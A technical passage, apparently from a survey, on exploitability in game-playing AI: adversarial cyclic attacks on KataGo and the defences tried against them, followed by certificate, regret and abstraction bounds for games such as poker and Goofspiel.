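Go players had used KataGo as an opponent and a teacher since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited this flaw, even though a person can learn how from a handful of game records. KataGo had been tested in public for much longer and more widely than any agent in StarCraft, Dota or Generals.io.

### Training on cyclic positions

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players sent in new examples. The original exploiter won steadily less often, and by May 2023 it lost all 50 games against a new network that used 32 visits.

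The repair failed against exploiters that kept training. The table shows results against successive KataGo networks. It gives each exploiter's compute, including that of any older exploiter it started from, as a share of the compute used to train the network it attacked.

| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Exploiter's win rate | Exploiter's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the defense | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
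| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

In the "gift" attack, which does not involve rings, KataGo needlessly lets the exploiter capture two stones, as if it could then take one back. But taking it back would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid, and the exploiter uses the delay to save a group that would otherwise have been lost. KataGo trained under this rule, and its network receives the forbidden moves as input.

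In February 2024, Wu added positions from the December attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attack's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to 0%, and the December cyclic exploiter's win rate at 4,096 visits from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the May 2023 exploiter for only 293 more GPU-days to produce the one in the last two rows of the table. This new exploiter used a larger, oblong ring.

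A different exploiter produced each win rate between May 2023 and May 2024, so the rise doesn't mean that the defense made KataGo worse. The May 2024 exploiter also won 35% of games against the December network at 65,536 visits, while the exploiter trained against that network won 27%, which shows that the earlier attack exploited only part of the weakness.

Win rates below 50% do not establish a lower bound above zero on exploitability, but they are still evidence of a flaw, because Tseng and colleagues judge that an amateur could defend against these attacks virtually every time.

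### Nine rounds of attack and defense

As a second defense, Tseng and colleagues tested a training loop in which each new exploiter became a training opponent. They started with the 2022 network and the original cyclic exploiter. In each round, they trained the network with 18% of its games against the latest exploiter and the rest against itself, then froze it and trained the exploiter to beat it. The network's training data still included games from all earlier rounds, so in effect it trained against a growing population of exploiters.

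| Round | Defense, GPU-days | Attack, GPU-days | Most visits the exploiter faced in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

For two rounds, the exploiter recovered easily and reached 1,024 visits. The researchers stopped round 3 at 256 visits to save compute. In round 4, the exploiter won only 3% of games when it first played the new network at 64 visits, and it made progress only after the researchers restarted it at 4 visits. They spent about 420 of that round's GPU-days on a detour they later thought unnecessary. Round 5 was so slow that they gave up at 32 visits.

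The next three attacks were fairly short, and during them the exploiters from rounds 6 and 8 never faced networks using more than 16 visits. The exploiters from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against networks using 16 visits or more, but the longer attack in round 9 produced an exploiter that beat the networks from all nine rounds, even at 4,096 visits. The networks from rounds 5, 6 and 8 had probably looked sound only because their own exploiters got stuck.

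All nine exploiters used variations of a cyclic attack. The group inside the ring was small in round 1 and very large in round 2. In rounds 4 to 6, it sat at the edge of the exploiter's own territory, and by the end of round 9 it had shrunk to a compact diamond. A person who knows how to stop one of these attacks can almost certainly stop them all, but the network had to learn to stop each one separately.

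Each network usually beat all the earlier exploiters when it used at least 16 visits, and training showed no sign of the cycling common in plain self-play. In PSRO terms, population members could win very little, but the discovery gap stayed large.

The round 9 exploiter won 59% of games against the final network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It used 26% as much compute as the network, counting all earlier rounds on both sides. Tseng and colleagues also trained two new exploiters that had never played the intermediate networks. One won 81% of games at 512 visits with 5% of the network's compute, and the other won 91% with 9%. Both still used cyclic attacks but won only 4% and 5% of games at 4,096 visits.

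The defense also made the network a weaker player. When both used 4,096 visits, the 2022 network that training started from beat the final network in 66% of games, while the round 9 exploiter won 59%. At that setting, the best lower bound on the final network's exploitability therefore comes from an opponent that was not trained to exploit it.

This experiment used a narrow form of population training. It added one exploiter per round and trained each from the previous one, so the exploiters were closely related. A league or PSRO could train several exploiters from different starting points and might find a wider range of attacks. The network had also finished its normal self-play training before it played any exploiter, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if an agent trained against a varied population from the start.

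### Replacing the convolutional network

KataGo, and probably all the other vulnerable programs, used a convolutional network, which combines information from small overlapping patches of the board. Wu suggested that these networks learn a local test for whether a group is safe, and that the test fails for large groups, such as a ring that stretches across much of the board.

Tseng and colleagues tested this idea by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program learned from its own games for 563 GPU-days. With 32,768 visits per move, it played at about the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals.

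An exploiter retrained against the transformer won 78% of games even when the transformer used 65,536 visits. The original exploiter, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. The retraining took about 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the compute used to train the transformer. Including the training of the original cyclic attack, the total was 4.7 times the transformer's compute. Relative to its victim's training, this attack used more compute than those on KataGo, mostly because the transformer had so little training.

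### Why the weakness persists

The transformer result rules out convolution as the sole cause. The transformer misjudged rings even on an 11×11 board, where they can't be very large. The type of network may still affect how severe the weakness is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that a network combining transformer and convolutional layers defended better against the cyclic exploiter than a purely convolutional one. Tseng and colleagues describe the mixed network as more robust but still vulnerable.

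With convolution ruled out, the researchers consider self-play a likely cause. An agent that only plays equally strong copies of itself may never face an opponent that builds a ring on purpose, and both copies misjudge the safety of the same groups. Programs from different developers have the same flaw, which fits this explanation because they all learned in much the same way. It remains a hypothesis, because neither team trained a Go agent from scratch against a varied population. The nine rounds show only that adding related exploiters late in training isn't enough to remove the flaw.

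KataGo's training data was too narrow, and the network also generalized poorly from it. Adding positions from a known attack to the training data does stop that attack, often quickly. Wang and colleagues also found that breaking a ring of stones by moving a single stone changed the activity of a few channels in one layer of the network, and that training on cyclic positions changed the same channels. But after training on a large number of rings, KataGo could handle the ones it had seen and still lost to slightly different ones.

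Limited search explains some of the other attacks. A reader's comment on the Alignment Forum copy of *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of their work, suggests that the gift attack and one of the late cyclic attacks delay the damage for more moves than the network can foresee. If so, more search should help, and the late cyclic attack's win rate did fall from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096. The original attack still won 72% of games at ten million visits, so a lack of search can't be the main reason it worked.

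### How much costlier the attacks became

These defenses could still be useful if they make a program harder to exploit. *Beyond the Board* (2024) reports that the new attacks took more training compute than attacks on an undefended KataGo. The clearest evidence comes from the nine-round network at high search settings. After 500 GPU-days, one of the two new exploiters was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits, sooner than the original exploiter had against the undefended network. But it needed more than four times as much compute to do well at 1,024 visits, and its win rate at 4,096 visits leveled off at 4%. The original exploiter had quickly become effective at high search settings once it worked at low ones.

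The total compute required for a successful cyclic attack on KataGo's official networks rose from 2,223 GPU-days in 2022 to 3,671 in 2024. KataGo's own training compute nearly doubled over the same period, so the attack's compute went from 10% of KataGo's to 9%. KataGo's loss rate against the attack at 4,096 visits fell from 97% to 75%. An attacker who already has a published exploiter only needs to retrain it, which took 293 GPU-days for the May 2024 network, or 0.7% of the network's training compute.

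All these compute figures are upper limits, since both teams used essentially the same attack algorithm. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to stop them, so a defender who wants to stay ahead has to spend most of its compute on finding attacks. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training of this kind could eventually make exploiting KataGo require a prohibitive amount of compute.

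### KataGo's newer networks

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and KataGo has changed considerably since. They left out a larger series that first appeared that month because supporting it would have required extra engineering. The strongest rated network listed on KataGo's training site is a much larger model released in April 2026. In mid-2026, the project also released transformer networks, which the Go analysis service AI Sensei describes as significantly stronger in its notice *Transformers are here*.

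The new networks' greater strength is little evidence that they resist cyclic attacks, because the site calculates its ratings from games between KataGo networks, none of which is trying to build a ring. The switch to transformers does not guarantee resistance either, since the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained was still vulnerable. Retraining the existing exploiters against the new networks would test their resistance, starting with the option that takes only a few hundred GPU-days.

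An ordinary match can't show how exploitable a Go program is. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match reported in 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). He won the deciding game with solid play that avoided big fights. Few people had expected him to win, even with a two-stone handicap in his favor and KataGo limited to 20 seconds per move. A few years earlier, a far weaker player had used the cyclic attack to beat KataGo after giving it nine stones.

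## Proving an upper bound from part of the game tree

The attacks on KataGo produced only lower bounds on its exploitability. An upper bound must hold against every possible opponent, and computing one from an exact best response normally requires visiting every state of the game. Zhang and Sandholm (2020) show in *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games* that a proof of an upper bound can sometimes leave most of the game unexplored.

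### Pseudogames and certificates

A player has no reason to enter a branch of the game if the best possible result there is worse than what the player can get elsewhere. To rule out such a branch, we only need an upper bound on the player's result there.

A pseudogame is a game tree in which some branches are unexplored. Each unexplored branch has only a lower and an upper bound on player 1's payoff, which must hold whatever the players do inside the branch. These bounds often follow from the rules. For example, nobody in poker can win more chips than the opponent has, and the result in Go is always a win or a loss.

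For policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, let $\alpha(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ be player 1's average payoff if every unexplored branch pays its lowest amount, and $\beta(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ the average if every one pays its highest. Then

$$\underbrace{\max_{\pi_1'}\beta(\pi_1',\pi_2)-\min_{\pi_2'}\alpha(\pi_1,\pi_2')}_{\text{proved gap}}\;\ge\;\mathrm{NashConv}(\pi_1,\pi_2)$$

The first term is the value of player 1's best response if every unexplored branch gave player 1 the highest possible payoff. The second term is calculated the same way for player 2. Neither player can do better than this in the real game, so half the proved gap is an upper bound on exploitability.

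A certificate consists of a partly explored tree and a pair of policies. Checking it takes one best-response calculation for each player over only the explored part, so the time depends on the size of the certificate, not the size of the game. The policies can do anything in the unexplored branches, because the payoff limits there hold however the players act.

Suppose player 1 can enter either an explored part of the game, worth 0.3 when both sides play well, or an unexplored branch worth between −1 and 0.2. Switching to the branch could earn at most 0.2, which is less than the 0.3 guaranteed by the explored part. The proved gap is therefore zero, and the policies are an exact equilibrium even though the branch remains unexplored.

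If the unexplored branch could give player 1 as much as 0.5, player 1 would still be guaranteed 0.3 in the explored part but might gain another 0.2 by switching. NashConv would then be at most 0.2, and exploitability at most 0.1. The true values may be lower: if player 1 could actually get only 0.4 in the branch, NashConv would be 0.1 and exploitability 0.05.

### Choosing what to explore

To shrink the gap in the second case, someone has to look inside the branch. Zhang and Sandholm's algorithm finds the branches worth opening in any two-player zero-sum game. It starts with nothing explored and repeats these steps:

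1. Solve the current tree twice, once with every unexplored branch paying player 1 its lowest amount and once with every branch paying its highest. The values of these two versions, $V_{\text{low}}$ and $V_{\text{high}}$, enclose the value of the real game.
2. Let each player be optimistic. Player 1 uses its equilibrium policy from the high version, and player 2 uses its policy from the low version.
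3. Expand every unexplored branch that these two policies can reach when they play each other.
4. If they reach none, stop and return the pessimistic policies, which are player 1's from the low version and player 2's from the high version.

The pessimistic policies always have a proved gap of $V_{\text{high}}-V_{\text{low}}$, so a user who doesn't need an exact solution can stop once this difference is small enough.

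In the example, $V_{\text{low}}$ is 0.3 and $V_{\text{high}}$ is 0.5. An optimistic player 1 enters the unexplored branch, so the algorithm expands it. Suppose player 2 moves next and has ten actions, one of which ends the game and gives player 1 only 0.1. Player 2 can limit player 1 to 0.1 in this branch, so player 1 prefers the explored part in both versions. The gap falls to zero without the algorithm exploring the other nine actions.

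The stopping rule works for a simple reason. Call the optimistic policies $x$ and $y$. In the high version, $x$ earns at least $V_{\text{high}}$ against any opponent. In the low version, $y$ holds player 1 to at most $V_{\text{low}}$. If $x$ and $y$ never reach an unexplored branch together, their average payoff $u(x,y)$ is the same in both versions, so

$$V_{\text{high}}\le u(x,y)\le V_{\text{low}}$$

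Since $V_{\text{high}}$ can't be below $V_{\text{low}}$, the two are equal and the gap is zero.

Zhang and Sandholm solve the two versions by linear programming instead of CFR. CFR usually leaves some probability on every action, which would make the algorithm expand branches that an exact solution avoids.

### How much of the tree a proof needs

Zhang and Sandholm ran the algorithm on several small games until the gap was zero. The last column of the table shows how much of the tree remains after deleting the nodes that the final proof doesn't use:

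| Game | Nodes in the full game | Explored | Needed for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 4 cards | 2,229 | 27.5% | 13.2% |
| Goofspiel, 5 cards | 55,731 | 20.5% | 15.3% |
| Goofspiel, 6 cards | 2,006,323 | 13.3% | 8.5% |
| Goofspiel, 5 cards, prizes in random order | 8,530,656 | 21.7% | 16.3% |
| Goofspiel, 6 cards, no hidden bids | 2,006,323 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Leduc, 5 ranks | 197,736 | 13.3% | 6.5% |
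| Leduc, 9 ranks | 1,181,512 | 11.7% | 4.4% |
| Leduc, 13 ranks | 3,578,472 | 9.4% | 3.0% |

This version of Leduc allows any number of raises, so its full tree is infinite, and the table counts only the part with at most 12 raises in a row. The algorithm never explored beyond that point. With 13 ranks, it solved the full game exactly after exploring 337,312 nodes.

The percentage of the tree explored falls as the games grow, but the number of explored nodes still rises quickly. In ordinary Goofspiel, it rose from 11,415 with five cards to 266,756 with six. In both Goofspiel and Leduc, the number is roughly the size of the full game raised to the power 0.85. If the same relationship held in no-limit hold'em, which has $10^{160}$ decision points, a proof would need to explore more than $10^{130}$ of them.

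Proofs are much smaller in games with no hidden information, such as the Goofspiel variant in which player 2 sees player 1's bid before choosing its own. NashConv measures how much each player could gain by changing its policy alone, so a proof can ignore positions reached only when both players depart from their policies. Suppose the players alternate for $d$ moves with $b$ options per move, giving $N=b^d$ possible endings. If player 1 always makes the move its policy prescribes, only player 2's $d/2$ choices can vary, and the proof has to cover $b^{d/2}=\sqrt N$ endings. Fixing player 2's policy instead adds another $\sqrt N$. With ten options and ten moves, the proof has to cover only about 200,000 of the ten billion endings.

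Alpha-beta search, the classic method of chess programs, finds a proof of about this size if it tries the best moves first. *Othello is Solved* (2023) reports solving about 1.5 billion later positions to prove the result of perfect play from the starting position of the full-sized game, which meant searching about $1.5\times10^{18}$ positions in total. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) reports a search of Othello on a 6×6 board that expanded less than 1% of the positions the rules allow. Nearly 43 billion of the expanded positions are needed only for the proof, not for playing well. A proof of this kind is far out of reach for Go, because even the square root of its $10^{170}$ positions is $10^{85}$.

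Games in which both players make a single hidden choice also have small certificates if a small gap is acceptable. Each player can come within $\varepsilon$ of equilibrium by mixing only about $\log N/\varepsilon^2$ of its actions, so a certificate needs roughly $\sqrt N\log N/\varepsilon^2$ nodes. An exact certificate can be much larger because some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have only one equilibrium, and it uses every action.

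### Why hidden information can require nearly the whole tree

Both extremes have small approximate certificates, but some games in between do not. Zhang and Sandholm prove this with repeated matching pennies. In each of $T$ rounds, both players pick heads or tails, and player 2 wins if the coins match. After each round, player 2 sees what player 1 picked, but player 1 never sees player 2's picks. Each round is worth $1/T$ of a point, so the total score lies between 0 and 1. Each player has $2^T$ possible sequences of picks, so the game has $N=2^{2T}$ endings.

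Suppose player 1 prepares $K$ sequences and picks one at random before the game. A best-responding player 2 knows the list and sees player 1's earlier choices, so it can rule out sequences as the game goes on and guess the likelier coin each round. Player 1 wins a round only when that guess is wrong, and a short list soon makes it predictable. The entropy argument in the proof implies that player 1 wins at most $\tfrac12\log_2 K$ rounds on average. With 1,024 sequences and 100 rounds, the bound is 5 rounds, while an equilibrium policy wins 50 on average. To win nearly half of $T$ rounds, player 1 needs $\log_2 K$ to be close to $T$.

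The certificate also has to account for every possible deviation by player 2. Player 2 has $2^T$ sequences of its own, and each combination of the two players' sequences leads to a different ending. If the certificate left many of these combinations unexplored, player 2 would often reach an unexplored branch by choosing at random. The upper limit on its payoff there is what it would get by winning every remaining round, so the proved gap would be large.

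Zhang and Sandholm prove that a certificate with gap $\varepsilon$ needs at least on the order of $N^{1-c\varepsilon}$ nodes, where $c$ is a constant. For a small gap, this is close to the whole tree on a logarithmic scale. The simplest way to save nodes is to leave the last rounds unexplored. With 25 rounds, leaving out the final one removes three quarters of the endings but produces a gap of 0.04. Leaving out half the rounds reduces the tree to about $\sqrt N$ endings, with a gap of about 0.5.

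The asymmetry between the players matters because player 1 sees nothing, which lets player 2 play almost perfectly with a mixture of only about $T/\varepsilon^2$ sequences. The Leduc figures show that not every game with hidden information is this difficult.

A small certificate may be hard to find even when one exists. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a certificate within a constant factor of the smallest one, even with the entire game tree available. The proof uses a game in which player 1 picks one of several sets, and player 2, without knowing which, names an element. Player 1 wins if the element is in the chosen set. The sets explored in a certificate must together cover every element, because player 2 could otherwise name one they miss. Finding the smallest such collection of sets is the set cover problem, which is hard even to approximate.

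A small certificate can also be hard to find when the algorithm can learn about the game only by exploring it. Suppose player 1 enters a 20-digit binary password. If it is correct, player 1 wins; otherwise, player 2 decides who wins. The smallest certificate is the 20 moves of the correct password, but an algorithm with no hints may have to try about a million passwords to find it.

### Games known only by playing them

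The 2020 algorithm needs to be able to open any node and learn the exact probability of every chance event. Many simulators only let users play from the beginning and watch what happens. Zhang and Sandholm (2021) extend certificates to this setting in *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games*. The simulator must still provide the available actions and payoff bounds at each node, but the algorithm estimates the chance probabilities from the games it plays.

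These estimates contain sampling error, so the algorithm widens the payoff limits at each chance node $h$. After $t$ games, it moves each limit outward by the range of payoffs still possible from $h$, multiplied by

$$\rho(h)=\sqrt{\frac{|A_h|\ln 2+\ln(t^2Cn)}{2\,t_h}}$$

Here $t_h$ is the number of games that have passed through $h$, $|A_h|$ is the number of possible outcomes there, $C$ is the number of chance nodes found so far, and $n$ is the number of players. For a two-player game that starts with a single coin flip, the margin is 3.2% of the payoff range after 10,000 games and 0.4% after a million. All the limits hold at once with probability at least $1-2/t^2$, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

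As before, the algorithm solves an optimistic and a pessimistic version, then plays its next game with the optimistic policies. This draws it toward branches that could still turn out to be valuable. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the smallest gap it has proved after $T$ games, $\varepsilon_T^*$, satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\varepsilon_T^*\le 2C_T\sqrt{\frac{2M}{T}}+\frac{N_T}{T}$$

where $C_T$ and $N_T$ are the numbers of chance nodes and of all nodes explored so far, and $M$ grows like $\log T$. For a fixed game, the gap therefore shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\log T/T}$, and making it ten times smaller takes somewhat more than a hundred times as many games. The bound depends only on the explored part of the game, however large the rest may be.

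No algorithm can improve on this rate if its guarantee has to become more reliable as it plays more games. Zhang and Sandholm show this with a choice between a sure payoff of 1/2 and a gamble that wins 1 with a probability slightly above or below 1/2. If that probability differs from 1/2 by $\varepsilon$, telling which option is better takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ trials, and more for greater confidence.

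Solving two versions of the game after every play takes a lot of computation, so a second algorithm replaces the exact solutions with single steps of a method such as CFR. It also works with more than two players, but then certifies only a weaker, correlated kind of equilibrium. The gap that is easiest to compute is not guaranteed to shrink at the proven rate. An alternative gap has that guarantee, but in practice it is useless until the number of games played reaches roughly the square of the number of explored nodes.

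In four-card Goofspiel (54,421 nodes) and 13-rank Leduc (166,366 nodes), every version of the method proved a nontrivial upper bound on the gap after fewer games than the tree has nodes. A bound counts as nontrivial if it is smaller than the full range of payoffs, which is 20 points in Goofspiel and 26 in Leduc. The experiments therefore show that the approach works in small games, but not that it quickly produces a tight bound.

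### Certifying an agent that already exists

Both algorithms choose the policies they certify, so they can favor policies that are easy to prove safe. Someone evaluating a trained network can't choose its policy, but can still compute an upper bound in a similar way. They fix the network's policy, assume that every unexplored branch gives the opponent the highest payoff possible in that branch, and compute the opponent's best response. Averaging the results from both seats gives an upper bound on the network's exploitability.

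An unexplored branch loosens the bound more when chance and the network are more likely to play toward it. If the network enters a branch with probability 0.001 and payoffs there run from −1 to 1, leaving it out adds at most 0.002 to the bound in that seat. But the opponent's choices don't count toward this probability, so the evaluator has to explore nearly everything the opponent might do and run the network at each position. A network that gives every action some probability is even harder to evaluate, because an exact proof may need the whole tree. Zhang and Sandholm leave open whether the smallest certificate for a given pair of policies is easy to build.

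Later work on evaluating a given agent has mostly checked the whole game. Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, had language models write the weights of small game-playing networks directly, without training. Comparing each network's moves with independently computed values at every reachable position proved six of the ten networks correct, in games with up to 104,399 positions. Two chess endgame networks failed their checks, succeeding in only 0.57% and 9.13% of cases against full resistance.

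In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) let an agent depart from equilibrium to take advantage of weak opponents, but only after it computes a best response over the full game tree to check that its new policy stays within a set limit on exploitability. In Leduc, the check takes about 3 milliseconds, and no policy the agent used exceeded the limit of 0.15 chips per hand. A method that used the same opponent model without the check reached an exploitability of 2.04 chips per hand. The check certifies the policy the agent actually plays, but it works only in games small enough to traverse.

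One way to avoid computing an exact best response is to give the opponent information it wouldn't have in the real game. This can only help the opponent, so the result is an upper bound on exploitability. Haugh and Wang (2014), in *Information Relaxations and Dynamic Zero-Sum Games*, propose such bounds for games that are hard to solve even when one player's strategy is fixed. The bounds can be loose. In the one-bet poker game, letting player 2 see the card tripled the exploitability figure.

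*Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler, 2023) presents a verifier for fixed, trained neural strategies in auctions and contests with continuous bids. It divides the possible signals and bids into a grid, simulates many games and searches the grid for the best response. The result is guaranteed to be an upper bound only in the limit of an infinitely fine grid and unlimited simulations, and only if payoffs and strategies change smoothly. On a coarse grid, the verifier can miss profitable bids and underestimate the loss. The running time also grows quickly, from about two minutes for a two-stage game to five hours for a four-stage game.

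Evaluators can certify a population of trained policies with much less computation if they consider only deviations within the population. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) applies this idea to PSRO, where estimating the payoff of each pair of policies takes many simulations. A player's gain from switching alone depends only on pairs in which at least one policy belongs to the equilibrium mixture. With 50 policies per side and four in each mixture, evaluators need to simulate only 384 of the 2,500 pairs. The certificate doesn't cover a newly trained exploiter, so the discovery gap could still be large.

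*Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) shows that, for games in general, a network's exploitability cannot be bounded by its error in imitating a policy that already has a certificate. A small average error can include large mistakes in the rare situations that an exploiter seeks out. The paper derives bounds for particular games from how sharply the best response changes when a policy changes slightly, but an evaluator would first have to establish that sensitivity for the game being evaluated.

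## Upper bounds from training regret, simplified games and search

A certificate gives an upper bound on exploitability by exploring part of the game. Other theorems give a bound in advance, based on how an agent learns or searches for a move. These theorems apply to much larger games, but a bound is useful only if it is lower than the most a player could lose under the rules.

### The regret bound for CFR

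Zinkevich and colleagues prove how fast CFR's regret must shrink. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs, $|\mathcal I_i|$ the number of information sets where player $i$ acts, and $|A|$ the largest number of actions at any of them. After $T$ iterations, the player's average regret satisfies

$$R_i^T\le\frac{\Delta\,|\mathcal I_i|\sqrt{|A|}}{\sqrt T}$$

Regret matching keeps the average regret at each information set below $\Delta\sqrt{|A|}/\sqrt T$, and a player's average regret for the whole game is at most the sum of these bounds over that player's information sets. The two players' average regrets add up to the NashConv of their average policies, so exploitability is at most half the sum of the two players' bounds.

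Limit hold'em allows four bets per round, worth one big blind each in the first two rounds and two in the last two. Each player can therefore lose at most 24 big blinds, and $\Delta$ is 48. A player never has more than three actions. Bowling and colleagues count $1.38\times10^{13}$ information sets for the two players together, after merging equivalent suits, and ran 1,579 iterations to produce Cepheus. The bound is then

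$$\frac12\times\frac{48\times1.38\times10^{13}\times\sqrt3}{\sqrt{1579}}\approx1.4\times10^{13}\text{ big blinds}$$

This bound is 14 trillion big blinds per game, while the measured exploitability is about 0.001. The bound would fall below 24, the most a player can lose, only after about $6\times10^{26}$ iterations, and each of Cepheus's iterations took an hour.

Much of the excess comes from assuming that every game reaches every information set. Any particular combination of cards is rare, and CFR weights its regrets accordingly. Zinkevich and colleagues note that a tighter bound for poker doesn't depend on how finely the program distinguishes cards. The probabilities of all possible deals add up to one, so only the number of betting sequences matters. Limit hold'em has 6,378 sequences after which a player must act, and using that number in the formula gives about 6,700 big blinds. This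 is two billion times smaller than the looser bound, but still almost 280 times the most a player can lose.

Cepheus used CFR+, for which Tammelin and colleagues proved a bound twice as large. Their bound also applies only to a weighted average of the policies from all iterations, whereas Cepheus plays the latest policy. Its developers also computed an average policy but discarded it after measuring that it was more exploitable. The evidence that Cepheus is nearly unexploitable therefore comes entirely from the exact best-response calculation.

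A solver can get a tighter upper bound on exploitability by adding up the positive regrets it has recorded, instead of assuming the worst case at every information set. This requires exact regrets for the whole game. Anyone who can compute those can usually also compute a best response, which gives exploitability exactly.

### Solving a simplified game

Fewer information sets make the regret bound smaller, which is one reason to solve a simplified version of a game, called an abstraction. *Automated Construction of Bounded-Loss Imperfect-Recall Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games* (2018) defines an information abstraction as one that merges information sets with the same available actions, so that a player must act the same way in all of them. The regret bound applies only within the simplified game. Zinkevich and colleagues solved a version of limit hold'em with 57 million information sets,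 and their solution was exploitable for 2.2 mbb/g within that version. Hyperborean 2007, which the same research group also built with CFR, was exploitable for 298 mbb/g in the real game.

The one-bet poker game shows how this can happen. Suppose the abstraction merges High and Low, so player 1 must play both cards the same way. At the equilibrium of this simplified game, player 2 calls every bet and player 1 averages 0 whatever it does. In the real game, an opponent who can tell the cards apart can earn 0.5 on average against player 2's policy by betting with High and checking with Low. Player 1's policy still guarantees 0. Exploitability is therefore zero in the simplified game and 0.25 in the real one.

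A simple way to bound this loss is to imagine changing the real game's payoffs until the merged situations are identical, so that merging them loses nothing. Suppose no payoff has to change by more than $\delta$, and the solution's exploitability in the simplified game is $\varepsilon$. Restoring the real payoffs can raise the first term of NashConv by at most $\delta$ and lower the second by at most $\delta$, so

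$$\text{exploitability in the real game}\le\varepsilon+\delta$$

Differences in the chance probabilities would need a similar allowance. Merging equivalent suits in limit hold'em changes no payoffs, so $\delta$ is zero and the simplification is exact. In the one-bet game, a called bet pays 2 with High and −2 with Low. Merging High and Low would require setting both payoffs to 0, so $\delta$ is 2. The resulting bound is eight times the true exploitability and no lower than the maximum the rules allow.

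Kroer and Sandholm (2014), in *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games*, give more general guarantees that hold whichever algorithm solves the simplified game. They also show how to use a bound to choose which situations to group. In games with certain properties, finding the best grouping for one level of the game is a clustering problem, where the distance between two situations is how much merging them would raise the bound. If the payoffs at all the situations are on the same scale, an efficient algorithm can come within a factor of two of the best grouping.

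A bound for a simplified game depends on how the merged situations differ, which is hard to determine. Two poker hands of almost equal strength can have very different payoffs if the opponent's hand falls between them, since one wins the pot and the other loses it. With stacks of 200 big blinds, the difference can be 400 big blinds. A bound based on the largest difference is then useless, and a better one has to account for how often such cases arise across all the later cards and bets. Zhang and Sandholm note that abstraction methods with guarantees don't scale to games as large as no-limit hold'em.

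The strongest poker programs therefore used abstractions without guarantees. They include Libratus, which beat four professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em in 2017, and Pluribus, which beat elite players in games with more than two players. Many abstractions also have imperfect recall, meaning the program discards details from earlier rounds to free memory for finer distinctions in the current one. This violates an assumption of CFR's proof, and Bowling and colleagues call such abstractions "powerful (but unsound)."

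A more detailed abstraction doesn't guarantee a less exploitable policy either. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) restates a theorem that, if the opponent plays the full game, refining a player's abstraction can't make that player's equilibrium policy more exploitable. Under the same condition, the policy is the least exploitable one that the abstraction can represent. The theorem doesn't hold if the opponent's side is abstracted too.

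Simplifying the opponent's side of the game can make a policy much more exploitable. CFR-BR used the same abstraction as Hyperborean 2011 but looked for the abstract policy with the lowest exploitability in the real game, and the result was about a third as exploitable. Nearly two thirds of Hyperborean's exploitability was therefore avoidable without changing how it grouped cards.

Recent work has improved abstractions without proving bounds for them. Li and Huang (2026), in *Abstraction Agent*, had a language model read a game's rules, propose strategic features such as how easily a hand could be overtaken, and score each hand on them. A standard clustering algorithm then grouped the hands. They tested the groups on two no-limit endgames with one public card still to come, where they could compute exploitability exactly. The table shows it as a percentage of the pot, compared with grouping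 hands by their expected chance of winning:

| Number of groups | Endgame 1, language model | Endgame 1, chance of winning | Endgame 2, language model | Endgame 2, chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.4% | 3.4% | 13.6% | 10.9% |
| 50 | 1.4% | 1.9% | 4.8% | 5.9% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.6% |

With 50 groups, an older method that also considers how much the last card could change a hand's strength did better than both, at 0.5% and 2.5%. The results are exact for these endgames but don't bound exploitability in the full game. Li and Huang also applied the method to Riichi Mahjong, where they could only check whether the groups made strategic sense.

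### Search during play

DeepStack avoids merging its own hands by solving a new lookahead at every decision, using a neural network to estimate the value of later play. To keep these separate solutions consistent, the program stores a limit on what the opponent should be able to earn with each possible hand. Each new solution must stay within those limits, so the opponent can't gain by steering the game from one lookahead into another.

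The theorem in *DeepStack* covers the two remaining sources of error. If the network's values are always within $\varepsilon$ of correct and each search runs $T$ iterations of CFR, then

$$\text{exploitability}<k_1\varepsilon+\frac{k_2}{\sqrt T}$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants that depend on the game. More search reduces only the second term, and a proved limit on that term may be very loose. A typical DeepStack lookahead has about ten million decision points. Applying the general CFR bound to it after 1,000 iterations gives over 100 million big blinds, although players have only 200 each.

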